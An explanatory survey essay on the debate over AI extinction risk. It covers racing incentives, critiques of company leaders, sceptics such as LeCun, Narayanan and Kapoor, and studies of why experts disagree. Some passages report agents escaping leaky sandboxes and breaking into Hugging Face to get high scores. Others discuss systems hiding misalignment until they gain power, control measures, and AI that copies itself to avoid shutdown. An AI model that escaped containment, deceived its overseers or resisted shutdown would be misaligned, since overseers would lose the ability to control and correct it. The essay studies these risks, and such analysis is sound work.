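Starting changes a party's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does, so each party does best to start if *r* is below 1. If *r* is below 0.5, both are better off when both start than when neither does. If *r* is between 0.5 and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does best to start but both end up worse off than if neither had. Company leaders usually describe their situation this way. If *r* is above 1, a party that starts hurts itself even if its rival has already started, so "they will do it anyway" does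 not justify starting.

The result changes if a second process of recursive self-improvement adds no danger. Suppose that such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. If both parties start, each then gets 1 − *r*. When *r* is 1.5, a party whose rival has started gets −0.5 by starting too and −1.5 by holding back, so it should start. If its rival holds back, it gets −0.5 by starting and 0 by holding back, so it should hold back. Either both start or neither does, and each outcome is stable once the parties expect it.

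Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and one candle would be enough to burn the house down. If one neighbour lights candles every evening, the other gains no safety by sitting in the dark. But it would be strange for both to keep lighting them when they could agree to stop. Conitzer suggests that AI developers may have drifted into this position because they got into the habit of pushing ahead when the risks were small.

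In this second version, the more damage a party expects from the technology, the more certain it must be that its rival will start building for that to be a good reason to start too. When *r* is 1.5, starting is the better choice if the chance that the rival starts is above one in three. When *r* is 10, the chance must be above 90%.

Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two versions. Which one is closer to the truth greatly affects how much danger a second project would add. It would add little if, as MIRI argues, present methods would give any superintelligence the wrong goals, but more if disasters come mostly from separate accidents, because each project could have its own.

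The model also leaves out some of what the companies care about. It treats both parties' projects as equally dangerous, whereas Anthropic argues for building on the grounds that its own project would be safer than a rival's and would make the rival's safer too. The model also includes no extra loss for being left behind, which is what Bessent fears. If that loss were 1, then in the last row of the table a party whose rival had started would get −2.5 by holding back and −2 by starting, so it should start too, even though the damage adds up. Conitzer's own main reservation is that nobody understands the risks of recursive self-improvement well enough to put a value on *r*.

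### Commercial interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried but argues that he puts his commercial ambitions first, since he is not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing that Amodei wants governments to require of everyone.

Karpf also doubts that the embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who sits among Anthropic's employees, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

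Amodei responds that he wants governments to make outside evaluation compulsory, and in November he outlined legislation that would include this requirement. This answers the point about state power but not the one about pay. A rule can also be good even if it suits the company that proposes it. A better test is whether companies support rules that go against their own interests, and their record is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares. But the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in Massachusetts and other states.

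### Taking part speeds up the race

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leading company can influence its rivals more, but it also gives them more to catch up with. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. His evidence that other companies copy good practices comes mostly from his own experience of recruiting, and nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

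Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that the time Amodei wants to gain would be enough. He thinks developers would need many years to make the risk very small, and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume the work as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building AI first, but he would only slow down, because he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

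### Warnings as marketing

Some people suspect that the companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful. Conitzer doubts that any company would base its marketing on how much damage its product could do. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced by Zeteo that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues "are actually just fucking scared".

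Such a promise is easy to make, and a warning about the distant future could still make a product seem impressive. The fall in AI stocks is better evidence against the marketing theory, because it suggests that investors saw the calls for a slowdown as bad news. Anthropic also planned to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though companies routinely list dangers in investor documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. The marketing theory also doesn't explain Coxon's resignation well.

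## The view that extinction risk is overstated or draws attention from present harms

Researchers who think the fear of extinction is misplaced hold two views that people often confuse. Some expect AI to stay under human control because of how the technology works or how slowly society adopts it. Others object to making extinction risk a priority, arguing that talk of it serves the companies that build AI and takes attention away from harms AI already causes.

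Researchers can believe that extinction risk is overstated without believing that concern about it draws attention from present harms, or the reverse. Lazar and colleagues accepted in 2023 that the risk might be growing, but still thought other harms were more urgent. Yann LeCun dismisses the risk altogether and is building a new kind of AI.

### What LeCun thinks current AI lacks

Yann LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

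LeCun gave some of his reasons in Seoul in October 2026, according to a Korean-language report, *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026). He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, and that it is not clever enough to control humanity. He added that it understands the physical world poorly, so robots will need a new kind of AI that can predict what happens next. He expects gradual progress in many fields, which he thinks rules out the sudden arrival of a machine that could dominate people. He considers developing AI safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards.

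LeCun has long offered a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. A model writes its answer in pieces about a word long. If each piece has an independent chance *e* of sending the answer off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is 1% and the answer has 500 pieces, that probability is less than 1%. But the calculation assumes that a model never repairs a mistake, whereas current agents run their code and try again when it fails. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem is also hard to reconcile with the formula.

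LeCun's exception for mathematics and software allows for such results, but it is a big one because AI research consists largely of both. A system that excelled at nothing else might still help build a more capable successor.

He also wants to build systems without these limits, so his confidence has to rest on how people will design them. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, his 2022 paper, describes a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the one with the best score. The system cannot change part of the scoring by learning, so designers could use that part to write in restrictions that hold whatever task a user sets. This would partly answer MIRI's complaint that training gives a system goals nobody chose. However, the written rules would have to cover everything the designers care about, which is Norbert Wiener's problem again.

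LeCun has also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that humans have this wish because they evolved as social animals. This is a good reply to the fear of vengeful robots, but the argument from instrumental convergence does not depend on such a wish.

He has "zero concerns" about the incidents of 2026 either, including the break-in at Hugging Face. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. He called the incidents totally preventable and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test AI.

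People who worry about misalignment can accept most of this account. An agent that is meant to get a high score and does so by breaking into another company has done what its developers asked in a way they did not want. A better sandbox would have stopped it. The two sides disagree about whether developers will keep building good enough sandboxes as agents become more capable, and a leading company's failure to do so in this case is not reassuring.

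### Whether superintelligence makes sense

In June 2023 Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun in a public debate in Toronto to argue, against Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, that AI research does not pose an existential threat. She objects mainly to assumptions about what intelligence is. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she warns against treating success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, since the remaining obstacles may be of a different kind. She also argues that intelligence is not produced by the brain alone. In her view, human reasoning depends on having a body, emotions and a culture, and nobody has shown that it could be separated from these and scaled up.

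Mitchell applies this to stories in which a superintelligent machine destroys humanity by following an order too literally. A machine able to outwit everyone would need enough common sense about people to know that nobody wanted to die. This is a strong objection to those stories, but a weaker one to the fear that training produces the wrong goals. A machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as people can understand natural selection and still use contraception.

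*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) attacks the concept of AGI itself. It questions whether even humans are truly general, and recommends that AI specialise. It proposes a different target, an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do". This target is no safer than AGI, because a system that could learn to beat people at persuasion, hacking and weapons design would worry MIRI just as much.

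The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but doubts that it would lead to extinction. He writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that a machine with the motive and intelligence to attack humanity would still have to kill every person, and that he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would do so. He found the lack of such an explanation the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His objection applies to literal extinction and has less force against a permanent loss of human power, which could leave many people alive.

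### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case against the forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. Readers often took "normal" to mean unimportant, so Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

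They separate progress into stages that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start to use the products, and organisations eventually restructure around them. The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The real benefits took about 40 years, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

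Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in warning doctors early.

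AI has become much more capable since then, but Narayanan argues that it has not become much more dependable. He presented new measurements in a July conference talk, published as Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A business can safely hand work only to the first kind, but the tests he examined do not distinguish between them. His team measured reliability separately and found that, across models released over about two years, it rose by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy rose sharply.

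The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes, among other claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. Even if AI does spread slowly, that is a better argument about jobs than about catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The same is true of a system that escapes from a laboratory. Slow adoption did not stop OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face's computers during a test.

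### Control without perfect alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a second argument, about control. They divide the feared route to disaster into two steps. First a capable AI system gains power, and then people lose control of it. Alignment researchers mostly work on the second step and try to make even a very powerful system safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power in the first place.

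Engineers already have many ways to do this. They can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, stop it automatically when it crosses a limit, or monitor it with a simpler, more reliable program. The 2025 essay doesn't recommend that a person approve every action, because either reviewers under pressure start to approve everything or their company loses business to a less careful competitor.

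*AI as Normal Technology* argues that market forces should help make AI safer, since badly controlled AI makes bad products. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence after taking more risks. But the paper acknowledges that the market did not work this way for social media, where it is hard to prove which company caused a harm. If one company's AI escaped and caused damage all over the internet, it might be easy to prove which company was responsible, but too late to prevent the damage.

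Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid either was on a path to the Earth or was not, and better measurements settled the question. A forecast of nuclear war is different, because we cannot measure today what leaders will decide in ten years.

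The distinction is useful, but it does not make the risk smaller. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that present methods produce systems that seek power, and a one-in-four chance of catastrophe if they do. The risk is then 5%, the same as for an undisputed danger with a one-in-20 chance of catastrophe. Research is more valuable in the first case, because it could move the estimate from 5% to 25% or to zero. That is a reason to fund the research, as Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, but it can also be a reason to wait for the answer before building more capable systems.

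Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies catch faulty AI systems early because they hand over responsibility in stages. A robot that broke traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips quickly, for example, would never get a more important job. This works for visible faults, but a system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine the system's internal workings, an advantage it doesn't have over them. They say how much this helps depends on how well researchers learn to interpret what they find.

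In his July talk, Narayanan argued that people should refuse to give AI some kinds of power. If AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, he said, that would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the systems were aligned. He thinks preventing this will take hard political work. Supporters of alignment research could answer that they would like to prevent it too, but want some protection in case the politics fails.

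### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy of *resilience*, strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, limiting the number of people who control dangerous AI.

In their later essay they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of AI and jobs but wanted "extraordinary" government action on safety. They argue that nonproliferation would delay the spread of AI only briefly, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. To enforce nonproliferation, governments would have to control which models companies release, and perhaps which research they publish, and the controls would grow as the technology spread. In the 1990s the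 US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it. It eventually gave up, and online banking now depends on encryption.

Resilience means building defences that do not depend on where an attack comes from. Governments could pay for security testing at hospitals, schools and power companies, reward people who report software flaws, and require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures would also help against attackers who do not use AI, and against a misaligned system that tried the same methods.

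This plan has weak points, and its authors admit several. Resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, which they say the US federal government isn't known for doing well. Their comparison with uranium also understates how hard it is to get enough chips to train the largest models, though chips are a much weaker barrier once a model exists and people can copy it.

A forum post, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), suggests that the policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that the West can't safely slow its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks. So people who disagree about the forecast may still want some of the same policies.

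### How these views changed in 2026

LeCun has not changed his view on extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect people to keep control of AI, but now pay much more attention to one way people could lose it.

In 2025 they expected automation to play a gradually larger part in AI research, and doubted that there would be a single moment when AI began to improve itself without people. They also thought regulators were right to concentrate, with some exceptions, on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. In July 2026 Narayanan said their framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, though this did not worry him much. By September he was treating one part of development, AI improving itself in a fully closed loop, as a target for regulation. He wrote that people can stay in control as long as they have enough opportunities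 to oversee the process, but that they could lose control in such a loop. He thought regulating it was more important and practical than regulating superintelligence or the amount of computing power.

That puts him close to some of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although he expects a different outcome. He still denies that recursive self-improvement would lead straight to superintelligence. Curing a disease, for example, requires clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, however capable the system that designed the drug. This is a good reason to doubt promises of quick cures, but it is less reassuring about danger, because someone who wants to cause harm does not have to run a clinical trial.

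In November the two researchers and Rishi Bommasani started a research organisation to study these questions. In their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They have begun to test whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first tests, which Narayanan described in July, each agent got a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that a human team had solved in work not yet published. Experts rejected the papers the agents wrote. Narayanan has since said that agents may overcome these limits soon, and that his argument doesn't depend on the limits.

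That is prudent, because some claimed limits have not lasted. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to having the flashes of insight behind great discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. Two months later, OpenAI published its Millennium Prize solution. Narayanan can point out that he expected AI to do best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof, but those tasks have turned out to include some of the hardest problems people have ever tried to solve.

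Dan Williams describes a similar shift among sceptics in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He divides the case for imminent superintelligence into claims about AI improving itself, becoming superhuman and transforming the world. Each claim covers both the direction of change and its speed, and his title suggests that one can accept the direction while doubting the speed.

### The argument from present harms and power

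A different group of researchers, including Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, argues that the focus on extinction draws attention from present harms. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google, Hanna is a sociologist at the institute, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that language models string words together without understanding them, and warned about the models' biases and environmental costs. These researchers also doubt the forecast of extinction, but their main complaint is about who benefits from it.

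Critics who hold this view point to harms that have already happened. Writing in Scientific American in 2023, Hanna and Bender cited wrongful arrests, growing surveillance and fake pornography made with AI. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had replied to the March 2023 pause letter by citing worker exploitation, data taken without permission and power concentrated in a few hands. They argued that people and companies cause these harms and should answer for them. If the public imagines that a machine has a will of its own, the company that built and sold it seems less responsible. They wanted governments to require companies to disclose their training data and to make clear when people are dealing with synthetic content.

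Some who hold this view also argue that warning of extinction serves AI companies' interests. An opinion piece published by Flux in 2024 points out that warning of a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than fixing the harm it is doing now. The warnings also make the company's product sound powerful, and governments that take the warnings seriously may turn to the same companies for advice.

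In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the wish to build AGI and the fear of it to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that shaping the very distant future is a key moral priority. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and put imagined future people ahead of those who are suffering now. They also consider AGI inherently unsafe, because engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Like MIRI, they conclude that nobody should be building it.

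Similar objections have come from outside this group. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) describes the editorial and disputes it. The UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports the Lords' view and argues that both sides neglect poorer countries. It notes that misinformation campaigns had done damage in Kenya before language models existed.

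Narayanan and Kapoor share much of this concern. They list discrimination, worse working conditions, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press among AI's likely effects, and say these matter far more than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, which the team takes as a sign that most researchers also see AI as normal. But some critics think even the label "normal technology" is too kind to the industry. The writer Audrey Watters rejects it in a talk on AI in education, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

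### Who gains from the warnings

Marcus thinks the warnings have backfired. He wrote in September 2026 that venture capitalists put billions more into AI each time someone warns that it will wipe out humanity. In his view, people who feared AI have made OpenAI and Anthropic richer and more powerful, which is dangerous in itself. Marcus signed the March 2023 pause letter, and now lists it among the publicity successes of the people he criticises.

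LeCun, by contrast, thinks the warnings are bad for business. He told Forlini that they frighten the public, hurt the industry and are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both views could be partly right if investors like to hear that a product is powerful and voters do not, but neither side offers much evidence. Investors may have been responding to what the models could do rather than to the warnings, and AI stocks fell when the companies' leaders called for a slowdown.

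Many of those who warn of the danger have no product to sell. Hinton left Google before speaking freely about it, Bengio runs a nonprofit, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Marcus himself cites Coxon and Evan Hubinger as good evidence that staff at AI companies really are afraid. On the other side, LeCun has a commercial interest too, since his company is developing an alternative to the language models he criticises.

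The charge of ideology is harder to answer this way, because nonprofits can have ideologies too. LeCun calls effective altruism "super toxic" and accuses its followers in AI laboratories of paranoia. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that more people were having second thoughts about letting the movement set the agenda for AI regulation. Effective altruists fund much of the research on extinction risk, which is a reason to check that research carefully. But their funding doesn't determine whether the argument from instrumental convergence is sound, and people outside the movement have reached similar conclusions.

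### Whether the two concerns compete for attention

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first and third took place in the United States, and half the participants in the second were British.

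Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years, or how serious it would be.

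The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of *present* harms, compared with the control group. The P-values are adjusted for the number of things the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually taken as a sign that a result is probably not due to chance.

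| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Seriousness | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

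If the headlines distracted people from present harms, the changes should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. An estimate from the published figures suggests that any fall in rated seriousness in that experiment was probably no more than 0.2 points out of ten. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading only about extinction.

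This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that reading a frightening story makes people stop worrying about other things. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a forum post, cites it to argue that people should assume such claims of distraction are false unless shown otherwise. Katja Grace had made a similar point about her survey, telling Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together" as reasons to be careful. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that the debate should not be "either-or".

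But most critics worry about competition for limited attention and money, which the experiments did not measure. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, while the public has heard about extinction for years. Participants could also worry about everything without giving anything up. A parliament has a limited number of days for debate, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on alignment can't spend the same money on discrimination. To test for this competition, researchers would have to look at budgets, laws and news coverage over time.

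Policies can also conflict even when the worries behind them are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some measures, such as making companies more transparent, help against both kinds of danger. Others help against one and worsen the other. If a few companies keep the most capable models to themselves, a superintelligence may be easier to contain, but those companies will have more power over everyone else. If anyone can download the models, power is spread more widely, but nobody can recall a dangerous model.

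## What the disagreement turns on

Surveys show how much AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction but seldom show why. Four studies have looked for the reasons. One surveyed researchers on how well they knew the arguments, and another had worried and sceptical forecasters debate each other for eight weeks. A third interviewed researchers about AI that does AI research, and the fourth used language models to compare what experts had said on a podcast.

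### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field argues that some researchers may be sceptical because they don't know AI safety research, rather than because they disagree with it. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part.

Their beliefs formed two clusters. One consisted of the beliefs that AI is a controllable tool, that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. The other consisted of the beliefs that AI is an uncontrollable agent, that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Someone who held one belief in a cluster was more likely to hold the others, but many people did not fit either cluster neatly. About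 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also asked how well people knew some terms from alignment research. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Field's abstract loosely says that 21% "had heard of" it, but some of the others knew a little about it or had heard the name. Field counts 63% as unfamiliar with the term, meaning they had never heard of it or had only heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always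 just switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

None of this shows that learning the arguments makes people worry. People who already worry have more reason to read about alignment and to take jobs where everyone uses its vocabulary. The safety researchers in the sample knew the terms best and worried most, which could produce the correlation even if learning the terms changed no one's mind. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts, so sceptics could argue that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

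Field also tested for cause and effect within the survey by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, but only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

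The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding test in April and May 2023, after its persuasion tournament had failed to bring the views of experts and superforecasters together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 safety researchers and well-informed generalists who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on an online forum and had a video call with an opponent every fortnight, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

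At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

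Yet each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other would have. Ignorance can't explain the disagreement among these 22 people, though it may explain why some researchers have no opinion on extinction. The 22 may have been unusually hard to persuade, however, because the institute chose them for their opposing views and the sceptics had already been through the tournament.

The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years. A world in which AI took power but most people survived would not count. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to this emphasis in a comment on the team's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024). Greenblatt thought extinction was perhaps a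 fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

### Questions that could narrow the gap by 2030

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the long-term risk. For each candidate question, they estimated how likely a yes was and how high the risk would be if the answer was yes.

The question expected to bring most pairs of opponents closer together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. The table shows one typical pair's estimates.

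| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before the answer is known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues averaged the two sides' views to put the chance of a yes at about 22%. The expected gap after the answer is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, only one point smaller than before. On the team's logarithmic measure, answering the question would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

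A yes answer would push this pair further apart. They would come closer on average only because a no, after several more years of progress, would reassure the worried one. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a yes than the sceptic in the table, raising their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of a yes, while the median concerned participant saw a 25% chance.

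Several topics that dominate the news had little effect on either group's estimate of the risk. The median person in each group would give the same estimate whether or not AI sped up American economic growth by 2030, wrote popular apps by itself, or became subject to compulsory government testing. AI solving new mathematical problems would barely change the estimate. So the famous proofs of 2026 should not change either group's estimate much, if its members answered sincerely in 2023.

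Participants expected to learn more from people they trusted. One of the most informative questions for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for the concerned it was whether leading alignment researchers would. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because well-informed people would change their minds in response to new evidence. But each side looks to different people for that sign. If several prominent alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, and the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%.

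### Facts, forecasts and values

People who disagree this stubbornly may do so because they value different things. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for such differences in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. Two language models separately split each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and supporting claims, and a third combined the results. The models also added unstated claims that a speaker seemed to rely on.

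The models then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair, and marked the claims that could not both be true. A disagreement counted as a "root" if settling another disagreement would not also settle it. The table compares the types of claim people made with the types they disagreed about.

| Type of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
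|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, although they were less than 40% of what people said. The rest of the root disagreements were about definitions.

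Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy stand near opposite ends of the debate, but both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulation by hostile systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run without a single bug for a century or more. They disagree about whether progress will be slow enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as something its makers design and can therefore control, while pessimists see it as a process whose results its makers cannot foresee.

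The guests were speaking in public to one interviewer, so their stated reasons may differ from their real ones. The choice of guests also shapes the result. Still, the models did detect disputes about values where one would expect them. In the debate over AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were about values, specifically whether a relationship with a machine is worth having.

The low figure for values also applies only to the question of how dangerous AI is, not to how much priority the danger deserves. The objections that Timnit Gebru and her colleagues raise to the focus on extinction are largely about priority, and better forecasts would not settle them.

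### Why company and university researchers differ

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that help develop better AI systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and held the interviews in August and September 2025 with the 25 who agreed. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

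Twenty interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. For example, if AI can already help someone design a weapon, faster research will soon produce AI that helps more. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would progress too fast for regulators, institutions or human understanding to keep up. Six worried that the first company or country to automate research would gain a lead nobody could close.

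Sixteen of the researchers interviewed expressed doubts about an intelligence explosion on technical grounds, so at least 11 must have had such doubts and still called automated research one of the most urgent risks. The interviews are weak evidence of how common this concern is in the field, because the team looked for people who had already published on the subject or had connections to others who had thought about it.

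Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while university researchers more often saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes the direction of the field, partly because even experts can rarely recognise such an idea in advance.

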